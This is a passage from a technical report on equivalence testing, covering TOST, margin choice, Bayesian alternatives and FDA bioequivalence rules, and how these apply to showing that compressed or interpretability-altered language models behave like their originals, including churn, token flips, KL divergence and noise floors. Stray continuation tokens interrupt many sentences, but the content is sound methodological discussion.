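With 200 documents, the standard error is 0.15/√200 = 0.0106. The ordinary t statistic is 1.13 (p = 0.26), so the difference is not significant. But t₂ = (0.020 − 0.012)/0.0106 = 0.75, which is below the cut-off of 1.65, so the researchers have not shown equivalence either. The 90% interval runs from −0.006 to 0.030, which extends past the margin of 0.020. A team that treated "not significant" as "the same" would report that behaviour was preserved, although the loss may well have risen by more than the margin.

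With 2,000 documents and the same mean and spread, the standard error falls to 0.0034. The ordinary t statistic is 3.58 (p < 0.001), and t₂ is 2.39. The difference is significant, and the researchers have also shown equivalence. The altered model is almost certainly a little worse, but by less than the margin.

These verdicts are two of the four possible combinations that Lakens describes. The table adds examples of the others.

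| Documents | Mean difference | 95% interval | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalence shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.012 | −0.009 to 0.033 | −0.006 to 0.030 | No | No |
| 800 | 0.012 | 0.002 to 0.022 | 0.003 to 0.021 | Yes | No |
| 2,000 | 0.012 | 0.005 to 0.019 | 0.006 to 0.018 | Yes | Yes |
| 2,000 | 0.002 | −0.005 to 0.009 | −0.004 to 0.008 | No | Yes |

With 800 documents, the researchers have shown that the loss rose, but not whether the rise is below or above the margin of 0.02. To show that it is above, they would need the whole interval to lie beyond the margin.

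Studies of language models also find differences that are statistically significant but within the margin. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, studied models in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks. They trained five versions with different routing and compared all ten pairs at a margin of 0.03 nats. Every pair passed TOST, although six of the ten showed a detectable difference. The result depends on the margin, since the pair with the largest observed difference, 0.023 nats, could not have passed at 0.02. To check that the test did not pass everything, they also tested a model with a conventional router, and its loss was 0.033 nats below that of the best of the five, outside the margin.

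*NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, gives a similar example that measures accuracy. All 12 models in the analysis scored equivalently in the two languages within a margin of 10 percentage points. Four of them still showed a statistically significant difference, of up to 4.8 points, which the paper describes as "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". The claim of practical equivalence is only as convincing as the 10-point margin, and many benchmark users would care about a gap of 4.8 points.

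Researchers can work out beforehand how much data they need. If the two models truly have the same average loss, the number of documents that gives an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence is about

n = [s(1.645 + 1.282)/Δ]²

where s is the standard deviation of the differences. The 1.282 leaves a 10 per cent chance of failure at each end of the margin. In the invented example this comes to 482 documents. If the true difference is 0.012, however, only 0.008 nats remain between it and the limit, and the researchers need about 2,170. Planning for a difference of zero therefore gives the smallest study that could work.

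This shortcut assumes a large sample, and in small drug trials such approximations can mislead. *Exact calculation of power and sample size in bioequivalence studies* (Shen, Russek-Cohen and Slud, 2014) gives a case with 50 subjects in which a published approximation puts the power at 80 per cent, but the exact value is 72 per cent.

Testing on more documents does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from training. To show that a *method* of altering models preserves behaviour, and not just that one altered model behaves like its original, researchers have to repeat the training as well. Knopov and Shvai re-examined a comparison of two ways of training image models, with two runs of each. The average scores differed by 0.0056 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was within the margin of 0.01, but the 90 per cent interval ran from −0.032 to 0.043. They estimated that with so few runs the study had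 about a 3 per cent chance of showing equivalence, and that an 80 per cent chance would take 12 runs of each method even if the two were exactly equal. The study's failure to show equivalence is therefore almost no evidence about whether the methods differ.

### Is any margin arbitrary?

The most common complaint about equivalence testing is that nobody can say why the margin should be 0.02 and not 0.03. Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that researchers can rarely justify a margin objectively, yet the 5 per cent guarantee holds only for the margin they chose. Recent practice partly supports this. The *NOLLI* margin matches the tolerance that the benchmark's designers had set for puzzle difficulty. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), which compares two ways of reading information from a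 model's activations, uses 0.03 because it is twice a tolerance of 0.015 found in the data. Both margins have a source, but neither is based on the practical consequences of a difference of that size.

Leaving out the margin only hides the arbitrary choice in words like "small", though. Readers can at least criticize a poor margin if it is stated openly. The makers of ximelagatran, a proposed alternative to the blood thinner warfarin, set a margin of 2 percentage points in the rate of strokes and clots, and the drug met it. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2018) recounts that FDA advisers judged the margin too generous, and that the agency refused approval partly for this reason and partly over possible liver damage.

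Fixing the margin early stops researchers from fitting it to the result, though it doesn't make the margin reasonable. Campbell and Gustafson describe an extreme case in which a team obtains a 90 per cent interval from −0.2 to 0.5, sets its margin at 0.51 and declares equivalence. Anyone who chooses margins this way will declare equivalence every time, whatever the true difference. The 5 per cent error rate holds when the margin is independent of the data, and fixing it beforehand is only one way to ensure this. When the maker of an inhaled insulin had not specified a margin, an FDA reviewer applied the agency's usual one for insulins, 0.4 percentage points of a standard blood-sugar measure. The interval ended at 0.3, and the agency accepted non-inferiority. Generic drugs also have a conventional margin, 80 to 125 per cent of the original's level in the blood. Language-model research has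 no such convention, so researchers who choose a margin after seeing the loss have little to justify it.

### Reporting the interval alone

Koobs and Koning would drop the test and report the smallest margin within which the data support equivalence. In the invented example, this margin is 0.030 nats with 200 documents and 0.018 with 2,000. Readers can compare it with whatever difference matters to them. Koobs and Koning argue that a pass or fail at one margin is the right summary only for the few people whose losses depend solely on which side of that margin the true difference lies.

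Their proposal is useful in practice because it works on studies that set no margin. For GPT-2 XL without layer normalization, the intervals that Baroni and colleagues published give a bound of about 0.036 nats on filtered text, again treating the two estimates as independent. That is small enough for a reader who would tolerate 0.05 nats, but not for one who would tolerate only 0.03.

Critics reply that such a bound is not a test, because every study "passes" at a margin computed from its own data. Campbell and Gustafson cite a related warning by the statistician Ng that if researchers claim equivalence at the narrowest margin their data allow, an identical second study would confirm the claim only about half the time. Koobs and Koning answer that a bound should be judged by its usefulness for decisions, and that their guarantee, that the bound exceeds the true difference with 95 per cent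 probability, is as formal as that of TOST. They add that readers may try several confidence levels and keep the bound they like only if the researchers used a more demanding method based on e-values, a measure of evidence that remains valid under this kind of choice.

A bound justifies saying that the loss rose by less than 0.018 nats. Calling the models equivalent also requires a judgement that 0.018 nats is negligible, and that judgement is more credible if the person making it has not yet seen the number. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) marks this distinction by calling its data-derived margins "exclusion bounds". One of its comparisons, with 33 observations, could exclude only effects larger than 0.427 standard deviations, and the paper classes it as inconclusive.

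### Bayesian alternatives

Bayesian statisticians object that TOST doesn't give the probability that the true difference lies inside the margin, which is what people want to know. A Bayesian analysis gives this probability by combining the data with a prior distribution, which expresses what was believed beforehand. If the prior treats all differences as equally plausible, the probability in the invented example is about 77 per cent with 200 documents and 99 per cent with 2,000.

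Lindley (1998), in *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, went further and argued that accepting a drug as equivalent is a decision, which should depend on how bad each possible error would be. He showed that using TOST amounts to assuming that the seriousness of an error jumps at the margin, so that accepting a difference just above it is a grave error and rejecting one just below it is as bad as rejecting an identical drug. He replaced the jump with a smooth curve, on which accepting a very different drug was 19 times as bad as rejecting an identical one. With a standard error of one fifth of the margin, his rule accepted observed differences up to 98 per cent of the margin, and TOST only up to about two thirds. For a margin of 0.02 nats, his rule would accept an observed rise of up to 0.0196, and TOST up to about 0.013.

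Lindley's criticism of the jump also applies to language models, since a loss increase of 0.021 nats is hardly worse than one of 0.019. But his own rule barely responds to uncertainty, and he suspected that his curve was too gentle and that something between it and the jump would be better. As with TOST, users of his method have to choose a margin, in his case the point at which accepting and rejecting are equally good, but they must also supply a prior and specify how bad each kind of wrong decision would be. A drug regulator can at least imagine the consequences of a wrong decision, but a researcher who publishes an altered model for others to study doesn't know what they will use it for.

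In practice, the choice between frequentist and Bayesian methods may make little difference to the result. The simulations in *re:Linde et al. (2021)* (2021) compared frequentist equivalence tests with two Bayesian procedures. One uses the Bayes factor, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. The other checks whether the most probable values fall within a "region of practical equivalence", which is also a margin. Once the thresholds were adjusted to match, the procedures declared equivalence in almost identical proportions of cases. A Bayesian who chooses the region or the threshold after seeing the data can therefore bias the result just as easily as a user of TOST.

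## How drug regulators establish bioequivalence

Since 1992, the FDA has recommended two one-sided tests for comparing drug products. It has also developed detailed rules on what to measure, how to run a study, and which data a company may leave out. Most of these rules address problems that researchers also face when comparing an altered model with the original.

Regulators typically assess bioequivalence for generic drugs, which are copies of another company's brand-name product. The copy has the same active ingredient in the same amount, but tablets also contain binders, fillers and coatings, which affect how quickly they dissolve and how much of the drug reaches the blood. US law calls the copy bioequivalent if the rate and extent of absorption "do not show a significant difference" from the original's. Taken literally, that wording would let a company pass by running a small, noisy study.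 The FDA instead asks companies to show that the difference lies within fixed limits.

### A standard study

The standard design is a crossover, in which each volunteer takes both products on separate occasions, in random order. FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026) describes how to run one (an ANDA is an application to sell a generic drug). At least 12 healthy adults fast overnight, swallow a single dose of one product with a glass of water, and eat nothing for another four hours. Staff usually take 12 to 18 blood samples from each person. After a washout period, the volunteers return and take the other product. The washout lasts more than five half-lives (a half-life is the time the body takes to remove half of the drug), so at most about 3 per cent of the first dose is left.

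The concentration of the drug in the blood rises as the gut absorbs the drug and falls as the body removes it. Researchers plot this concentration over time and summarize the curve with the area under it (AUC), which measures total exposure, and its peak (Cmax), which reflects how fast the drug entered the blood.

They then take logarithms of both. FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022), a draft of the agency's statistical guidance, explains why with a simple equation:

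AUC = F × D / CL

D is the dose, F is the fraction of it that the body absorbs, and CL is clearance, which measures how fast that person's body removes the drug. Clearance varies between people and scales the whole result, so the same difference between two tablets looks larger in someone who removes the drug slowly. On the log scale clearance becomes a separate term, and it cancels when researchers subtract one product's result from the other's within the same person:

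ln AUC(test) − ln AUC(reference) = ln F(test) − ln F(reference)

This assumes equal doses and a clearance that stays the same between visits. What remains is the effect of the tablet itself.

The researchers average these differences over the volunteers, calculate a 90% confidence interval, and convert it back from logarithms, which gives an interval for the ratio of the two products' geometric means. For the products to pass, the whole interval must lie between 80 and 125 per cent for both AUC and Cmax.

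Here is an invented example with 24 volunteers:

| Measure | Mean log difference | Standard error | Ratio of geometric means | 90% interval | Within 80–125%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.050 | 0.040 | 105.1% | 98.1% to 112.6% | Yes |
| Cmax | 0.120 | 0.065 | 112.7% | 100.8% to 126.1% | No |

This copy fails, although both observed ratios are well inside the limits, because the whole interval has to fit as well as the estimate. With the standard error for Cmax in this example, the observed ratio would have to be between about 89 and 112 per cent to pass. People sometimes misread the limits as allowing a generic drug to deliver 20 per cent less than the original or 25 per cent more. The FDA also asks companies to round the ends of the interval to two decimal places, so an upper end of 125.01 per cent fails.

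### Why 80 to 125 per cent, and why both measures

The limits of 80 and 125 per cent are symmetric on the log scale because 1.25 is 1/0.80, so the verdict doesn't depend on which product is the reference. With limits of 80 to 120 per cent, an interval from 81 to 100 per cent would pass, but swapping the two products would turn it into 100 to 123 per cent, which would fail.

According to the FDA, the width of the limits reflects a clinical judgement that a product outside them should not be on the market. The agency applies the same limits to a broad range of drugs, so companies don't have to justify a new margin for each one.

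Both measures must pass because two tablets can deliver the same total amount of drug, with identical AUCs, at very different speeds. One might release the drug so quickly that its peak concentration causes side effects, while another releases it so slowly that the concentration never gets high enough to work. Requiring both measures to pass doesn't call for a stricter significance level, for the same reason that the two halves of TOST don't, but it makes success harder. A copy with a 90 per cent chance of passing on each measure has an 80 to 90 per cent chance of passing on both.

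### Limits that adapt to the drug

Some drugs give very different results in the same person from one dose to the next, even when the tablets are identical. The FDA calls a drug highly variable if this variation is 30 per cent or more. With fixed limits, a company would need a great many volunteers to show that such a drug is equivalent even to itself.

For these drugs, the limits can depend on the reference product's own variability. Volunteers take the reference at least twice, for example in a four-visit study in the order test, reference, test, reference, or the reverse. Let σ_WR be the standard deviation of the reference's log results within one person. If the estimate is below 0.294, which corresponds to 30 per cent, the ordinary limits apply. Otherwise the company may show instead that

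(μ_T − μ_R)² / σ_WR² < [ln(1.25)/0.25]²

where μ_T and μ_R are the true mean log results of the test and reference products. Taking square roots gives limits for the ratio of exp(±0.893 σ_WR), which widen as the reference becomes more variable. The observed ratio must still lie between 80 and 125 per cent, so a very erratic reference doesn't excuse a large average difference.

Other drugs need tighter limits. A drug has a narrow therapeutic index if a small change in its dose or blood level could cause a serious treatment failure or a dangerous reaction. The blood thinner warfarin is an example. The formula is the same except for its constants:

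(μ_T − μ_R)² / σ_WR² < [ln(Δ)/σ_W0]²

For warfarin, the FDA has used Δ = 1/0.9 and σ_W0 = 0.10, which gives limits of exp(±1.054 σ_WR). The copy must also pass the ordinary 80 to 125 per cent test, so high variability cannot loosen the requirement beyond those limits.

| σ_WR | Limits under the rules for highly variable drugs | Limits with the warfarin constants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% to 125% | 94.9% to 105.4% |
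| 0.10 | 80% to 125% | 90.0% to 111.1% |
| 0.20 | 80% to 125% | 81.0% to 123.5% |
| 0.30 | 76.5% to 130.7% | 80% to 125% |
| 0.50 | 64.0% to 156.3% | 80% to 125% |

A narrow-index drug must also pass a comparison of variability, because a copy with the right average could still be dangerous if one dose came out strong and the next weak. Volunteers take each product twice, and the 90% confidence interval for σ_WT/σ_WR, the test product's variability divided by the reference's, must stay below 2.5.

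Scaling widens the limits as variability rises, so a company might exaggerate the variability. The FDA therefore tells companies to make sure extreme values have not inflated their estimate of it.

### Deciding the rules first

Before the study begins, the company writes a protocol specifying which products the study compares, whom the analysis covers, what the researchers will measure, how they will treat events such as a volunteer dropping out, and which summary statistic they will compare. The company also calculates how many volunteers it needs for at least an 80 per cent chance of showing bioequivalence. It may add volunteers after seeing results only if it planned this from the start and used a method that keeps the error rate at 5 per cent.

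The protocol has to name the method for handling missing data before the results are known. If a volunteer attends only one of two visits, one analysis drops that person entirely and another uses the data from the visit they attended. Either can be reasonable, but a company that chose after seeing both results could pick whichever one passed.

Some exclusions follow fixed rules that apply whether or not the result helps the company. With an ordinary tablet, researchers exclude a volunteer who vomits within twice the median time to peak concentration, since much of the drug may never have reached the blood. They also exclude results from a visit if the drug level in the blood before the dose was more than 5 per cent of that visit's peak.

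The FDA is much stricter about outliers. It does not let companies remove a result just because a statistical test flags it as extreme. They need a record, made at the time, that something went wrong, such as a clinician's note that a mouth check found an unswallowed tablet. It is not enough to give the outlying volunteers the drug again and get a normal result. An extreme value may be the most important finding in the study, because it might mean that a coating failed and released the whole dose at once, or that the products differ in a small group of people.

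Under this policy, the three sequences that raised the mean loss of GPT-2 XL without layer normalization to 130 would have stayed in the main analysis, because the test ran correctly and the altered model did fail on those inputs. The filtered result could still have appeared as a secondary analysis.

Companies must also submit every study of the same formulation, including failed ones, and should give the reason for each failure. Otherwise a company could repeat a study until it passed.

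### The scandal of 1989

Vitarine Pharmaceuticals won FDA approval for its copy of Dyazide, a blood-pressure drug, through fraud. For the bioequivalence study, it put the brand-name drug into its own capsules, so the study compared Dyazide with itself. The fraud came to light in 1989, during a congressional investigation into payments from generic-drug companies to FDA reviewers.

Equivalence studies are especially vulnerable to the trick of giving everybody the old drug, because it almost guarantees success, whereas it would almost guarantee failure in a trial meant to show that a new drug works better than the old one. Statistical analysis can't detect the substitution, because the data look exactly as they would if the copy were excellent.

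After the scandal, the FDA began requiring the organizations that run these studies to keep samples of both products for five years, so that inspectors can test them and verify which products were used. Companies also report the lot numbers, and the measured drug content of the two batches should differ by no more than 5 per cent.

The same error can happen by accident with models. If a script loads the original weights twice, or if the setting that switches on an alteration has no effect, the test will compare the original model with itself and show perfect agreement. Researchers can guard against this by publishing a cryptographic hash of each weight file (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does), keeping the files, and confirming during the test run that the altered component is gone.

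### The rules in 2026

The FDA issued final versions of both guidances in May 2026. The statistical guidance replaced one from 2001 and finalized the 2022 draft (FDA, 2026). It clarified the advice on sample size, outliers and events such as dropouts, and brought together the methods for highly variable and narrow-index drugs, which had been in a separate draft. Both guidances are recommendations, so companies may propose other methods, but some underlying requirements, such as keeping samples, are binding regulations.

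The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators agree on common standards, is writing a parallel series called M13 for ordinary tablets and capsules. M13A, on the design and analysis of the basic study, became final in July 2024. M13B, ICH's *Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (2026), followed on 4 August 2026. M13C will cover highly variable drugs, narrow-index drugs and adaptive designs, but it is not yet final, so regulators still lack a common standard for limits that adapt to the drug. Japan's regulator, PMDA (2026), listed M13C at the first drafting stage at the end of July. Zhang, Tampal and Raines (2025), in a presentation for the FDA titled *Navigating the Draft ICH M13B Additional Strengths Biowaiver Guideline*, estimated that a draft would be ready for public comment in June 2027.

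M13B explains when a company that has tested one strength of a tablet in people can skip the human study for other strengths. The tablets should normally contain the same ingredients in the same proportions, be made by the same kind of process, and dissolve similarly in the laboratory at three levels of acidity. For model families, the GPT-2 results are a reason to test an alteration at every size rather than assume that the result from one size holds for the rest, since removing layer normalization caused the enormous loss on the unfiltered Pile at only one of the four sizes.

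### From drugs to models

Most elements of a bioequivalence study have a counterpart in a comparison of models.

| Drug study | Comparison of models |
|---|---|
| Volunteer | Test item, such as a document or a question |
| Crossover | Running both models on the same items |
| Washout | Starting each item with an empty context |
| AUC and Cmax | Endpoints, such as average loss and the highest loss on any token |
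| Repeated doses of the reference | Repeated runs of the original model |
| Batch | Random seed of the training run |
| Lot number and stored samples | Hash and stored weight files |

The crossover is even more useful for models than for drugs. Some documents are much harder to predict than others, and running both models on the same documents removes this variation from the comparison. Suppose loss varies between documents with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, but the difference between the two models' losses has a standard deviation of only 0.15. If each model had its own set of documents, each set would have to be about 22 times as large to reach the same precision. A model with fixed weights also doesn't change between runs, so clearing the context prevents carryover between tests.

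Regulators' use of two exposure measures suggests that a comparison of models should have at least two endpoints. Average loss resembles AUC, since both add up an effect over the whole record. The highest loss on any token is closer to Cmax, and it would have revealed GPT-2 XL's failure even in a test long enough to dilute the failure's effect on the average.

A batch corresponds to a random seed because products made by the same recipe can vary from one batch or seed to the next. This variation matters for claims about a method of altering models, but not for claims about a single released model, since every user gets an identical copy.

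Scaled limits are harder to transfer. The equivalent of σ_WR is the noise floor, meaning how much the original model's results vary when researchers run it again. For loss on fixed text, the noise floor is close to zero, so the narrow-index formula would allow almost no difference. For randomly sampled answers, it depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. Researchers could widen their own limits by raising the temperature, so they would have to fix it beforehand at a value people use in practice.

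The rule for later changes to a drug is easier to apply to models. When a drugmaker changes a generic after approval and needs a new human study, the FDA recommends comparing the changed version with the reference product, not with the previous version of the generic. Otherwise, small differences could add up. For example, if five successive alterations to a model each raised the loss by 0.015 nats, each could pass a comparison with the previous version at a margin of 0.02 nats, but the final model would be 0.075 nats worse than the original.

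### Where the analogy fails

A small study of healthy people can support the approval of a generic drug because regulators accept blood concentration as a surrogate for the drug's effect. The generic and original tablets contain the same active molecule, and once it is in the blood, its effect doesn't depend on which tablet it came from. A similar concentration over time should therefore have a similar effect, even in patients outside the study.

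Regulators accept a drug's concentration in the blood as a proxy for its effect, but average loss is not an established proxy for a model's behavior. An alteration can change the computation throughout a network, which is more like changing the drug's molecule than changing the tablet. A model's output distribution is a better proxy, because a language model affects its users only through its outputs. But a match on the tested inputs doesn't guarantee a match on others, and researchers haven't agreed on how much the distribution can change before the difference matters.

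The drug limits would be too wide for comparing language models. Applying the range of 80 to 125 per cent to the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the actual next tokens would allow losses to differ by up to 0.223 nats. The fine-tuned controls for GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL differ by 0.144 nats on OpenWebText, so they would count as equivalent, although GPT-2 Large has about half as many parameters.

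Blood levels are not a suitable basis for comparing every drug. A skin cream acts on the skin and an antacid acts in the stomach, before or without entering the blood, so the FDA may ask for a trial that measures the effect in patients. By March 2026 the FDA had published 2,407 guidances for individual products, and 61 per cent of them recommended a study of drug levels in the body. The closest equivalent to these guidances for models would be a separate set of endpoints for each intended use.

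A drug's uses are also limited and known in advance. The label gives the dose, the route and whether to take it with food, and regulators base the study conditions on these instructions. If the label of a slow-release capsule says that patients may sprinkle the contents on soft food, the FDA recommends testing it that way, normally with applesauce. When a study requires a meal, the agency recommends one likely to alter the drug's absorption, such as two eggs fried in butter with bacon, toast, hash browns and whole milk.

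Unlike a drug, a general-purpose language model has no label listing its intended uses. Its users may give it a poem, a tax question or a program indented with tabs, and no study can cover every use. Researchers can still limit their claim by stating the languages, kinds of text and tasks for which they have shown equivalence. For GPT-2 XL without layer normalization, that list would have to exclude source code.

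## The view that the two models must agree case by case

A standard bioequivalence study and a test of a model's loss both compare two averages. The objection to both is that averages can match while every individual result changes. Suppose the original model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.8 in half of all contexts and 0.4 in the rest, and the altered model swaps these probabilities. The loss rises by ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats in half the contexts and falls by the same amount in the others, so the average stays the same. If only two tokens are possible in each context, the most probable token changes every time.

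Large changes seldom cancel this neatly, but small ones nearly do. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) studied quantization, which compresses a model by storing its numbers with fewer digits. They plotted how it changed the log-probability of each token in a test text, and the changes looked like symmetric noise around zero. Averaging removes most of this noise, but not all, because the probabilities have to sum to one. Independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats in every token's score raises the expected loss by at most 0.1²/2 = 0.005 nats. Individual probabilities can therefore shift by about 10 per cent while the loss rises by less than the smallest increase in the earlier table of altered models.

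Dutta and colleagues call loss and accuracy "capability metrics" because each describes one model alone. They argue that a compressed model is supposed to mimic its original, so researchers should also use "distance metrics", which compare the two models directly. The same argument applies to a model altered to be interpretable, since it is also supposed to behave like its original.

### Churn, flips and KL divergence

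Churn counts the items that exactly one of the two models gets right. It is easy to understand, but it requires a test with right answers and leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. Dutta and colleagues, who call churn "flips", left out these changes deliberately, partly because users may care less about them. Including them would have raised the reported figures by 19 per cent on HellaSwag and by 43 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Someone who wants to explain the original model's mistakes needs to count these changes.

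In this report, a flip is a change in the most probable next token. Researchers can count flips on any text by giving both models the same words and comparing their top choices at each position. The count gives the reversal of a near-tie the same weight as the reversal of a confident prediction. It also misses a fall in the top token's probability from 0.9 to 0.5 if that token stays on top. And it understates how much the models' generated texts will diverge, because after one flip the models continue from different texts. If each token had an independent 1 per cent chance of flipping, only 37 per cent of 100-token replies would be identical.

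KL divergence registers every change in the probabilities, including those that don't cause a flip. Researchers usually report its mean over all positions, but the same mean can correspond to very different numbers of flips. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured how the two are related in 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models. For one model on one collection of text, the flip rate rose roughly with the square root of the mean KL divergence. This is because a small change of size ε in the model's scores moves the gap between the top two tokens in proportion to ε, whereas KL divergence grows with ε².

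The number of flips for a given square root varied fourfold across models and texts, mainly because researchers average the KL divergence before taking the square root. If the divergence is 0.01 nats at every position, its square root is 0.1 everywhere. If it is instead 1 nat at one position in a hundred and zero elsewhere, the mean divergence is still 0.01 nats, but the mean of the square roots is only 0.01, which suggests about a tenth as many flips.

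Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, avoids this problem. In Felicio's data the flip rate was close to the mean total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05 and 95 per cent of ratios between 0.89 and 1.29. Reporting it alongside KL divergence requires no extra model runs, since both are calculated from the same pair of distributions. All these measures are averages over a test, so none rules out a severe change on a rare kind of input.

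### Evidence from compressed models

The best evidence on how often models with matching average scores give different answers comes from work on compression. Dutta and colleagues tested six quantization schemes on seven tasks. Accuracy changed by no more than about 2 percentage points, but churn reached 13.6 per cent.

About as many answers improve as get worse because models are less sure of their wrong answers, as Dutta and colleagues found, and so change them more often. On MMLU, the chat version of Llama 2 70B gave its chosen option an average lead of 0.76 in probability over the next when it was right, and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0 per cent of its right answers and 13.2 per cent of its wrong ones. Every changed right answer became wrong, and only some of the changed wrong answers became right, but there were enough of these to offset most of the losses. The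 cancellation is therefore a regular effect of small disturbances, and researchers should expect it in altered models too.

GPT-4 also graded the models' replies in 80 short conversations, and models with high churn did markedly worse. This suggests churn can reveal damage that accuracy misses. But heavier compression causes both more churn and worse replies, so the result doesn't show that churn is harmful in itself.

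Singh looked for the same pattern in public records of individual answers. The data contain 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task, with models from 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. The median churn was 12.0 per cent and the median net change in accuracy was 2.2 points, a ratio of 5.4. In 145 comparisons the two accuracies were exactly equal, but in 128 of these the models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, on 198 questions from one MMLU subject, the compressed model lost 34 right answers and gained 34 others.

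The ratio of about five depends on the size of the tests, so it is not a fixed property of compression. Most of the comparisons cover a single MMLU subject, with about 246 questions on average. With churn of 12 per cent on 246 questions, the net change would have a standard deviation of √(0.12/246), or 2.2 percentage points, even if neither model were better. Much of the typical net change could therefore be chance, and the same churn would typically produce a smaller net change on a longer test. The 128 comparisons are stronger evidence because they show directly that two models can have equal scores but give different answers.

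None of the 16 published claims that Singh audited stated a margin. Eleven gave enough information to check the size of the test and, reassuringly, 10 of those used enough questions for a margin of 2 points, assuming typical churn. A more serious problem is that none of the 16 sources released item-by-item results for the tasks behind its claim, so nobody else can calculate the churn.

These models were all compressed rather than altered to make them interpretable. Rounding a model's weights keeps its architecture the same, whereas removing normalization or most attention connections changes the computation and then requires further training. Churn in models altered for interpretability could be higher or lower than in compressed models, so it has to be measured directly.

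### How many questions a paired test needs

Churn also determines how many questions researchers need to show that two models have equivalent accuracy. Each question gets a score d, which is +1 if only the altered model is right, −1 if only the original is right, and 0 otherwise. The mean of d is the net change in accuracy, δ. The square of d is 1 when exactly one model is right and 0 otherwise, so its mean is the churn, c. The variance of d is c − δ², which is about c when δ is small, so the standard error of the mean of d over n questions is about √(c/n).

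Putting s = √c into the earlier planning formula for TOST gives the number of questions for an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence when the true difference is zero:

n = c[(1.645 + 1.282)/Δ]²

Singh illustrates the problem by comparing two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model, on 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Their average accuracies over five runs were 74.28 and 73.70 per cent. Between the two versions, 9.12 per cent of answers changed from right to wrong and 8.54 per cent from wrong to right, for a churn of 17.66 per cent. These changes mostly cancelled out, leaving a difference in accuracy of only 0.58 points. Singh calculates that, for a margin of 2 points, the test needs 2,730 questions to have 80 per cent power.

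That number is too low, because the calculation uses 0.842 where the formula above has 1.282. The smaller value gives each one-sided test an 80 per cent chance of success. Equivalence requires both to succeed, and if the true difference is zero each has a 20 per cent chance of failing. With 2,730 questions the two can't fail together, because the 90% interval is narrower than the range between the limits. The chance that one of them fails is therefore 40 per cent, and the power is only 60 per cent. To reach 80 per cent, each test may fail only 10 per cent of the time, and

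n = 0.1766 × (2.927/0.02)² ≈ 3,780

Singh's appendix on the method derives the standard deviation and justifies the 1.645, but does not divide the chance of failure between the two tests. All the sample sizes in the paper's planning tables therefore need the same increase of about 39 per cent for equivalence, though they are correct for non-inferiority, which takes only one test. The 10 claims in the audit that had large enough samples also meet the higher requirement.

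| Test | Churn | Singh's figure | Questions for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | About 1,040 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | About 1,640 |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | About 3,000 |
| The two Qwen versions on GSM8K | 17.66% | 2,730 | About 3,780 |

The first three rows use the median churn in Singh's data and the same margin of 2 points. GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, is harder than MMLU but needs about a third as many questions, because compression changed fewer answers on it. All four numbers hold only if the true difference is zero. If the two Qwen versions really differ by 0.58 points, showing equivalence would take about 5,400 questions.

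Passing this test shows only that the two accuracies are close. Two models with 17.66 per cent churn can pass if there are enough questions, because churn enters the calculation only as noise. Anyone who requires case-by-case agreement has to set a separate limit on churn. One test is enough, since churn can't be negative. For example, if the models disagree on 60 of 1,000 questions, the observed churn is 6 per cent and the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound is about 7.2 per cent, which would meet a limit of 8 per cent. A limit of zero would be unreasonable, because the original model often disagrees even with itself.

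### The noise floor

If researchers sample the original model's answers at random, its disagreement with itself, or noise floor, can be surprisingly high. A model with a 90 per cent chance of answering each question correctly will have a churn of 18 per cent between two of its own runs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), slightly more than the churn between the two Qwen versions.

Always choosing the most probable token removes this source of variation but leaves another. Computers round numbers at each step of a calculation, and the order of the steps can depend on the hardware and on how many requests it handles at once. The effect is usually tiny, but it decides the outcome when two tokens are tied. In the 16-bit format that Felicio used, the scores can take only widely spaced values. A median of 1.16 per cent of positions had an exact tie for first place, and in some tests the share was above 6 per cent.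 These ties accounted for most of the flips under the smallest perturbations, so a very low flip rate may be weak evidence of what the alteration did.

Training adds further variation. Singh compressed models with two methods that each tune the compressed weights on a small sample of text, and repeated this with five different samples. Under one method, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K varied by 4.8 points across samples, about eight times the average gap between the methods. In five of eight combinations of model and test, changing the sample could change which method scored higher.

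Scoring alone can cause apparent churn. In one of Singh's tests, the accuracy of an unchanged model rose from 23.2 to 56.6 per cent when a more lenient program extracted the answers from the same text. The stricter program had rejected hundreds of responses, many because the model put a dollar sign before the number. In a small follow-up on 200 questions, changing only the prompt format produced churn of up to 32 per cent, compared with an average of 28.7 per cent from compressing the model. Researchers who compare an altered model with published results for the original may therefore be measuring a difference between the tests.

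Simply checking that the churn is no higher than the noise floor is not enough. Let o be the original model's chance of answering a question correctly and a the altered model's. If their runs are independent, the expected churn between them on that question is

a(1 − o) + o(1 − a)

If the original answers a question correctly with probability o and the altered model does so with probability a, two runs of the original have an expected churn of 2o(1 − o), and two runs of the altered model have an expected churn of 2a(1 − a). Subtracting the average of these two from the expected churn between the models leaves (a − o)². The average of this excess churn over all questions is zero only if the alteration left the chance of a right answer unchanged on every question.

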